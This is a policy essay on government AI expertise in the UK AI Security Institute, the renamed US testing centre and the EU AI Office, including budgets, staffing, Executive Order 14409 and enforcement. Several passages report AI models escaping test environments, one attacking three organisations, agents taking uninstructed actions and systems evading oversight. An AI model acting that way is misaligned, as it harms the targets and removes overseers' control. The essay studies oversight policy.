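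The institute's advice has reached the top of government. In September 2026 Leung became its vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). Two months later the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

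Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He had announced a commitment to work on standards for the most capable systems in September, and had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing, so the letter did not start this policy. But it gave a prime minister a technical judgement from people who did not work for the companies concerned, which no one at DSIT could have supplied in early 2023.

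In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government committed to exploring how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. It is also working with the institute on plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Both efforts were still at the planning stage in October.

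### Where the experts had been

The updated *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* estimated that the whole field of technical work on AI governance had 18 to 25 full-time equivalents. Ten months later, the institute alone had 23 technical researchers. It could not have found that many within the field, and its reports show that it recruited from companies, universities and technical safety groups instead. People with the necessary skills existed, but most of them were working on something else.

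The institute's hiring counts against the claim that the separation left nobody for governments to hire. Technical safety research may even have helped, because it had produced people who knew how advanced models worked and cared enough about the risks to accept lower pay. The government needed such people because it had only the institute's mission to attract them. If they had spent the previous five years writing policy papers instead, they might have been less useful as testers.

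The hiring also partly supports the critics. If researchers could move into government work within months, some could have done so earlier, and DSIT would not have had to start with a single adviser. But the government would have had to offer them jobs. Hogarth's recruits arrived after Sunak had decided to pay for them, when recent advances had made the subject urgent, and nothing suggests that British ministers had tried and failed to build such a team before 2023.

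Some governments may not be able to do the same. Britain had Google DeepMind and several strong universities nearby, and it started recruiting before most of the countries that copied it. If ten other countries look for the same kind of researcher, there may be too few. In that case, a larger and better connected research community would have helped those countries more than it would have helped Britain.

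Better advice has not yet produced a British law on frontier AI, and a lack of technical staff cannot explain the delay. The government accepted the need for a law in its reply to the 2024 committee report and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2026, three years after the institute opened, MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

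## The US testing centre, from AISI to CAISSI

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Like the British institute, it hired people who knew how to test advanced models. It has since changed its name twice and lost three directors. In June 2026 the Trump administration told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

President Biden's administration put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) describes its two tasks as writing standards and guidelines for safe AI and evaluating the security of new models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not.

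The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in the White House. The head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4. So from early 2024, a policy official and a technical safety researcher ran the work together. Late that year, the American and British institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

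### Three names and one mandate

The institute outlasted Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Kelly left in February, writing that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. Two weeks later, news organisations reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer explains that this threatened the institute in particular because the cuts targeted staff still on probation, typically their first year, and most of the institute's staff were that new.

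The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", but Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities and on the risks of both domestic and foreign models. The group said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough money and authority.

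In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the centre's third name. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the change came after Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

| Name | From | Main tasks | Head |
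|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Guidelines for safe AI; tests of new models | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Voluntary standards; tests for security risks; assessments of foreign models | In 2026, Collin Burns for four days, then Chris Fall until July |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | Much the same as CAISI's | Arvind Raman, acting |

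NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security. The centre is supposed to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. These last two duties are in tension with testing, because an office that promotes American AI abroad has a reason not to publicise the technology's faults.

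### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. In both accounts, the government found a technical safety researcher willing to take the post and then decided against him.

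The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then xAI, Musk's company, had joined the arrangements it stayed out of in 2024. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft had presented its agreement as a way to combine the government's expertise with its own experience of running AI systems at scale.

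### Executive Order 14409

The same month, the White House prepared an order that would have given federal agencies 90 days to examine new models before release. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it a few hours before the planned announcement. The version he signed on 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to at most 30 days.

The order has two connected parts. The first is a classified benchmark that measures how well an AI model can carry out cyber attacks. The Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are responsible for developing it. The director of the NSA designates any model that scores above a certain level a "covered frontier model".

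The second part is a voluntary review in which developers let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. These partners are companies, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get early access so they can repair their systems before attackers can use the model. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the order as an attempt to balance security against innovation. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American technology from foreign adversaries as another aim.

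The order improves in one respect on Biden's, which used training compute to decide which models to cover. Testing what a model can do measures danger more directly, and the government now thought it had people who could run such tests. But most of them were to work at agencies that publish little.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order does not specify. Using outside assessors would take extra time, which is a problem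 when the whole review may last only 30 days, but they could check the benchmark before any model arrived.

The framework for these reviews has also remained secret. Semafor reported that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen the details on the day the White House was due to brief them. CBS News found in September that the White House had still not published it. The government then refused to give key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

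### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The centre could still test models and share its results within the government.

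The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Some officials disagreed with the new arrangement because they thought the order gave another group work the centre was already doing.

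The case for some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker choose which model to use, and a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. These are reasons to withhold test questions and working attacks, but not every result. The British institute keeps its methods for breaking safeguards confidential but publishes how quickly cyber capabilities are growing.

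The pause was also less complete than the first reports suggested, since the centre published assessments of two Chinese models in July. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. The centre compares models on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 200 points stronger should solve about 76 per cent of them, and one 400 points stronger about 91 per cent.

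The second assessment, conducted jointly with the British institute, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In the simulated 32-step network attack that the British institute had used that spring, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders. The sample is also small, and one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

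Both reports stated that the Chinese models' safeguards allowed them to help develop cyber attacks, which an attacker might want to know. Fear of misuse therefore cannot fully explain why the centre could publish these reports but not others. One possible reason is that American companies share confidential information when they let the centre test unreleased models, whereas anyone can download and test the Chinese models. Another is that weaknesses in Chinese models embarrass the administration less. The available evidence does not show which mattered more.

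The centre has also continued to publish guidance. In October it co-wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that breaks into another company's server because an attacker planted instructions in a web page does not count, since the attacker instructed it. The ten recommended practices, all voluntary, include limiting agents to a list of approved network connections, building ways to shut them down quickly, and notifying the government after an incident.

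A month later, NIST published a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 2027. NIST also lists guidance from earlier in 2026 on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release, as well as an agreement under which the centre helps the government test AI that it plans to buy. Developers and other testers can still learn a good deal about testing methods from the centre, but much less about particular American models.

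### What Congress tried to do

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role in protecting critical infrastructure, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. Concern about the pause therefore extended to the president's own party.

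The day before, the House Science Committee had voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law. Currently, the administration can reorganise or close it without asking Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the centre's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

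Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre needed. According to Transformer, a House rule also prevented the committee from authorising more than $20 million.

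Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of NIST, possibly to the Department of Energy, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and national security experience. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth, and this can conflict with warning the public about an American product. A move would remove that conflict but could disrupt a small team that has already had several changes of leadership.

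### Expertise without influence

The centre played a small part in the summer's most important decision about AI. After Anthropic released its new models, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them because of their hacking abilities, and lifted the controls about two weeks later. The centre's staff appear to have tested one of the models just before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and David Sacks, in which the test results counted for little.

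Anthropic gave the centre more credit. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of a result in its favour, and the public could not read the centre's account.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell does not give a reason. Arvind Raman became acting head of the centre while remaining director of NIST.

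In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. OpenAI had already called for more money and support for the centre. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the most detailed account of the centre's position that autumn. In it, two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

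Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan experts should make policy on such powerful systems. The Associated Press contrasts the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Publication lets outsiders notice when a conclusion does not follow from the tests. If the centre reports to the White House and publishes nothing about American models, they cannot tell whether politics has changed a finding.

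Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over export controls supports this view, since the centre's independence was of little use when nobody listened to its results. In Britain, Jade Leung advises the prime minister while holding a senior post at the AI Security Institute, and this seems to have helped the institute. But the British institute also publishes its findings. The American centre could have both access to the president and the freedom to publish. So far the White House has not explained the informal reporting or said how long the pause will last.

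The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. In September Trump had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would monitor it. The centre would be an obvious body to do the monitoring if it had the staff.

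### How small the budget is

ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

The two ratios of British to US funding differ mainly because only one counts a loan to the US centre. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for 2026, and the centre also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. At $1.30 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the appropriation alone and 5.7 times the appropriation plus half the loan.

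On either count, the centre has little money for its task. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, $10 million would have slightly more than covered the computing for one training run at the European threshold in 2024. Testing is cheaper than training, but the British institute has warned that the most informative tests may be expensive.

Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer releases list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This could partly reflect what the companies chose to mention, or what the centre was allowed to disclose. Transformer describes the centre's staff, who include Christiano, as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so in July the centre mainly lacked money and authority rather than skill.

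### The loss of biodefence staff

The White House lost more of its own expertise in biological threats, which officials increasingly fear AI could make worse. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people there worked on biosecurity. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a *Washington Post* investigation carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

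The *Post* relied on anonymous former officials, who said the work had passed to a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, and two CIA employees who knew little about the field. The administration also closed a health security unit in the National Security Council and removed all the staff of the White House pandemic office. It revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026.

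A White House official did not address the staffing changes, but said that the Biden-era policy had been inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people working on it. The official may be right, since a large staff can produce a weak policy, and Biden's separate compute threshold for biological models had little evidence behind it. But Trump had told officials to produce a stronger policy on screening buyers of genetic material by August 2025, and more than a year later it had not appeared. Having fewer specialists is one likely reason, although the administration's priorities may have mattered as much.

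There are signs of a recovery. OpenAI has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and officials have begun an initiative on the subject. These briefings can replace some of the missing knowledge, but the government is relying on a company for information about its own models.

### NIST's cryptographers

Another part of NIST has built its expertise in encryption over a much longer period. NIST's predecessor adopted a national encryption standard in the 1970s. In 2016 NIST opened a public competition for encryption methods that could resist attack by quantum computers, and published the first final standards in 2024.

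NIST therefore has specialists who know these standards in detail, and outside cryptographers spent years trying to break the candidates before the agency adopted any. If someone finds a new attack, NIST already has people who can assess it.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the testing centre. Anyone with the right training can check an encryption standard without a company's permission, because the mathematics is published. An AI model can change every few weeks, and the centre needs the developer's cooperation to test it before release. But the cryptographers also have an established role and a public process in which outsiders can see the evidence and challenge the conclusions. The centre has had few of these advantages since June 2026.

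### What better-connected research could have changed

The centre's first two years count against the claim that the separation left the American government without technical advice. Within months of its creation, a leading technical safety researcher was working there beside a director with experience in economic policy. Burns was willing to join even in 2026. The government had people who could test models, and then made them less useful through its choice of directors, a small budget and a ban on publishing much of their work.

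Closer ties between technical safety and governance researchers would not have stopped the White House from removing Burns, kept Cairncross from halting the reports, or raised a spending limit in the House. A law passed in 2024 might have protected the centre, but it would have needed support in Congress.

The separation may have mattered indirectly. Because so much technical safety research took place in a few companies, a qualified director was likely to come from one of them and inherit its political enemies. If more technical people had worked in universities and policy institutes, the administration might have found someone as skilled as Burns with no link to Anthropic. This is speculative, and Fall lasted only three months despite having no such link.

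The secrecy also means that Congress is now shorter of advice than the executive branch. The NSA may well have learned a great deal about AI models since June, so the executive branch as a whole could be better informed than it was under Biden. Members of Congress have to decide how to regulate these systems and how much to spend on testing them, but Budd had to write to the White House to ask that they be allowed to read the government testers' findings.

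## The EU AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces a law, whereas the British and American testing bodies examine new models by agreement with the companies that make them. The Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to these models, fine their developers and order a model off the market. The law covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows.

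### Duties that are hard to check

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. An official can see whether a summary exists without knowing how to train a model. Article 55 of the AI Act adds four duties for models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These duties need much more technical judgement:

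- **Evaluation.** Developers must test their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. An official has to know what the best methods are and whether the developer used them properly.
- **Risk assessment.** Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which means judging how an ability seen in a test could lead to harm outside it.
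- **Incident reports.** Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay. An official has to judge whether the report explains what went wrong and whether the proposed repair would prevent it from happening again.
- **Security.** Developers must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. How much protection is adequate depends on who might try to steal it.

When legislators wrote the first of these duties, tests for many of the risks did not exist. In *The Need for Technical Research & Expertise in Support of AI Governance*, a summary of the 2024 position paper, Soder adds that even the available tests might not measure what they were supposed to. The phrase "state of the art" let legislators require tests without describing them, and the standard rises as research improves. But a developer who uses the best available test complies even if that test is poor.

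### Powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while legislators were still negotiating the amendment, explains that the powers come from a separate group of articles.

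The Commission can start by requesting information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. It can also evaluate the model and require the developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

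The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which keeps the test questions secret.

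In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the law. On paper, the AI Office therefore has two powers that the British institute lacks, a right to test models and a way to stop a release.

### Staff

The Commission planned from the start for 140 people (Eunews, 2024), but spread them across the whole office. Besides supervising models, the office promotes European AI research, robotics and uses of AI in fields such as weather forecasting and cancer diagnosis. An early critique in European Business Review objected to counting them all as enforcers, and noted that the Commission had promised 200 staff for the team enforcing its law on online platforms.

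The best official figure comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. A member of the European Parliament had asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. In her reply, which Pisonero Hernández quotes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, and that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. So the unit had at least 20 technical specialists, while the British institute had more than 100.

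| Date | Whole office | Units that supervise general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (plan) | 140 | Not given |
| 2025 | More than 125 | Not given |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 in AI Safety |
| August 2026 | Not given | 71 in AI Safety and in Regulation and Compliance together |
| 2027 (plan) | Not given | About 110 in the same two units |

The figures for August 2026 and 2027 come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission announced 38 additional staff just before enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), but it is unclear how many of them are in the total of 71. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. On present plans, the office would have about two-thirds of that number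 in 2027.

The office found junior specialists sooner than leaders. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Its early hires for AI safety included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But the AI Safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). At that point the office still lacked a lead scientific adviser, a year after applications had closed, but it has since filled the post.

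Many of the new jobs are contract posts, and the EU's staff rules normally reserve these for citizens of member states. That excludes most British and American researchers, who make up much of the field.

### The scientific panel

The Commission can get advice from some of the experts it cannot easily hire. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). They serve for two years, most work at universities, and no more than three can come from any one country. They can alert the office to systemic risks, and they advise it on evaluation methods and on which models to classify as posing such risks.

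The panel's members, as listed by the European Commission, include many people from both technical safety and governance research. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI are members, as are Miles Brundage, lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, and Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on ARC Evals' study of autonomous replication. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge. In October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves.

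The panel's members are highly qualified, but they have other jobs and first met as a panel only shortly before enforcement began. The Commission can also appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing any outside expert, it must consider whether that person or organisation has had a contract with the developer concerned, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard, but the testers with the most experience of frontier models usually gained it under agreements with the companies, so the Commission may have to choose between an evaluator who knows these models well and one who is clearly independent.

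### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

Article 55 lacks the detail a developer needs to follow it, so the Act called for a code of practice to fill in the details. The AI Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments in September 2024. Independent experts led four working groups through three drafts and delivered the final text in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties took effect. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way.

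The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Oliver and Bommasani introduce the transparency chapter, which sets out three measures for documenting a model. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains most of the difficult technical material. Its chairs and vice-chairs included Bengio, Anderljung and Anka Reuel, first author of the 2024 position paper. They also included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who in spring 2023 had been the only frontier AI researcher at the British ministry DSIT.

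The people who had complained about the lack of technical tools helped write the rules that depended on those tools. If separating technical safety from governance research had left the Commission without advisers, the shortage would have been apparent during the drafting, and it was not. Developers also commented on the drafts and had separate workshops with the chairs, so some of the detail probably came from the companies that the code would bind.

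Even good advisers could not supply research that nobody had done. The safety chapter asks developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. This requires a risk model, which breaks a threat into steps and gives each a probability. For a biological attack, the developer might start with the number of people who would try, then estimate what share of them would get usable instructions from the AI model, what share of those could make the agent, and what share of those could release it.

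Multiplying these numbers gives an expected number of attacks, but it also compounds the errors in them. If experts can narrow each of the four numbers only to a range whose top is three times its bottom, the highest possible result is 81 times the lowest (3⁴). Nuclear engineers multiply probabilities in a similar way, but they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records of people trying to build weapons with the help of an AI model. Two developers could follow the code honestly and reach very different estimates, and an official would struggle to show that either was wrong.

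Other parts of the code were unclear for reasons that had little to do with science. Commitment 8 requires developers to decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses how to interpret this commitment, with legal analysis, practices from other safety-critical industries and a checklist for developers. It appeared in October 2026, 15 months after the code.

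### Contracts for the missing tests

The AI Office has also paid researchers to develop tests. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, mentioned this in reply to the essay that held up Vela Uniform as a model for AI governance. He disagreed with the essay's claim that policymakers have no way to direct research towards the tools they need. He said the AI Office had asked for the evaluations and benchmarks it needed to enforce the Act, and many organisations had applied and formed consortia. He thinks the main problem is that policymakers do not understand the risks or do not prioritise them.

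CeSIA is one of the organisations working with the office on evaluations of harmful manipulation. Segerie therefore knows the process first-hand but also has an interest in defending it. The example refutes the strongest version of the essay's claim, since officials asked for research and researchers responded. The essay's author replied that the request also proved that the tools were missing, and that such exchanges should be continuous instead of restarting with each law.

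Segerie also conceded in the original comment that a lot of time-consuming research that would have been useful for the Code of Practice had not arrived quickly enough. Segerie had published a list of projects on risk modelling, and progress on them had been slow. The concession is significant because Segerie thinks research is not the main problem, yet the code relies on risk models throughout its safety chapter. It also fits the charge against the separation better than most of the evidence from Brussels. Building a good risk model requires someone who knows what AI models can do and someone who has thought about how much risk a government should accept, and few people were doing that work together before 2024.

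The Commission also has its own research arm, which has published six studies of methods and benchmarks that could shape how the Commission enforces the rules, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*.

### The first enforcement case

Two accidents were the first test of the law. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

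On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they had received requests.

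Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models in the EU, found the supervisors very cooperative before August. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "simple request for information" was more complicated than its name suggests, and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He credits the office with preparing well.

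In October the Commission turned to the two accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One of the subjects Virkkunen listed that month was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. A unit staffed largely by cybersecurity specialists is well placed to judge the answers. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

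By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that it could do so that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and neither company immediately commented.

The main obstacle so far is legal, because the Act exempts research and both accidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment, but several legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as raising this question. More engineers in the AI Office would not resolve it. Better contact between lawyers and technical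 researchers might have resolved it, if someone had pointed out before 2024 that a model can do serious damage while its developer is still testing it. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a poorly managed test could end with the model spreading, so the idea was available while legislators were negotiating the final text.

Critics mostly want the Commission to go further. In May, members of the European Parliament warned that the EU's rules were inadequate for models like Mythos (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). In November, CeSIA, Pour Demain and The Future Society called on the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluations and fines, in an open letter also signed by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be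 able to check claims about training compute and test results. CeSIA's Segerie had offered the evaluation contracts as evidence that officials can get the research they need, but evidently the contracts had not yet given the Commission the means to check what developers told it.

### A law ahead of its tests

The AI Act did lead to some new tests. Without Article 55, the Commission would have had little reason to pay for evaluations of harmful manipulation, which companies have less incentive to study than their models' ability to write code. Because of the Act, experts also wrote down what a proper risk assessment contains, though they could not make its numbers reliable. Adequate tests still do not exist, so if legislators had waited for them, the Act would not yet have passed.

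For now, though, the Commission depends heavily on the companies. In its first months of enforcement it used its power to ask questions, and it learned of both accidents after the companies had discovered them. Some dependence is normal. Medicines regulators also rely on trials that drug companies run, but they have long-established rules for a valid trial and enough specialists to recheck the data. The AI Office has the legal right to a model's weights, but perhaps only a few dozen of its staff could test them.

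This dependence has more to do with slow recruitment than with a missing research field. The Act passed in 2024, but the Commission did not appoint a head of the AI Safety unit until the end of 2025, and the scientific panel began work only two months before enforcement. The Commission could have appointed both sooner, since neither had to wait for new research. Earlier joint work on risk modelling would have given its staff a better standard for judging what developers send them, and the lack of that work is the most plausible harm from the separation in Brussels. Such work would not have shown whether the Commission is willing to examine a model in detail when its developer objects, which the Commission has not yet tried to do.

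## Other explanations for the shortage: pay, lost advisory bodies and political will

The European Commission gained the right to inspect AI models before it had many people who could inspect them. Slow recruitment explains much of the Commission's shortage, but other governments have also been short of technical staff, which suggests a more general cause. Companies pay far more than governments do. The US Congress closed its technology advisory office in 1995, long before technical AI safety and AI governance became research fields. Some campaigners think politicians have never wanted technical advice on AI enough to look for it or act on it.

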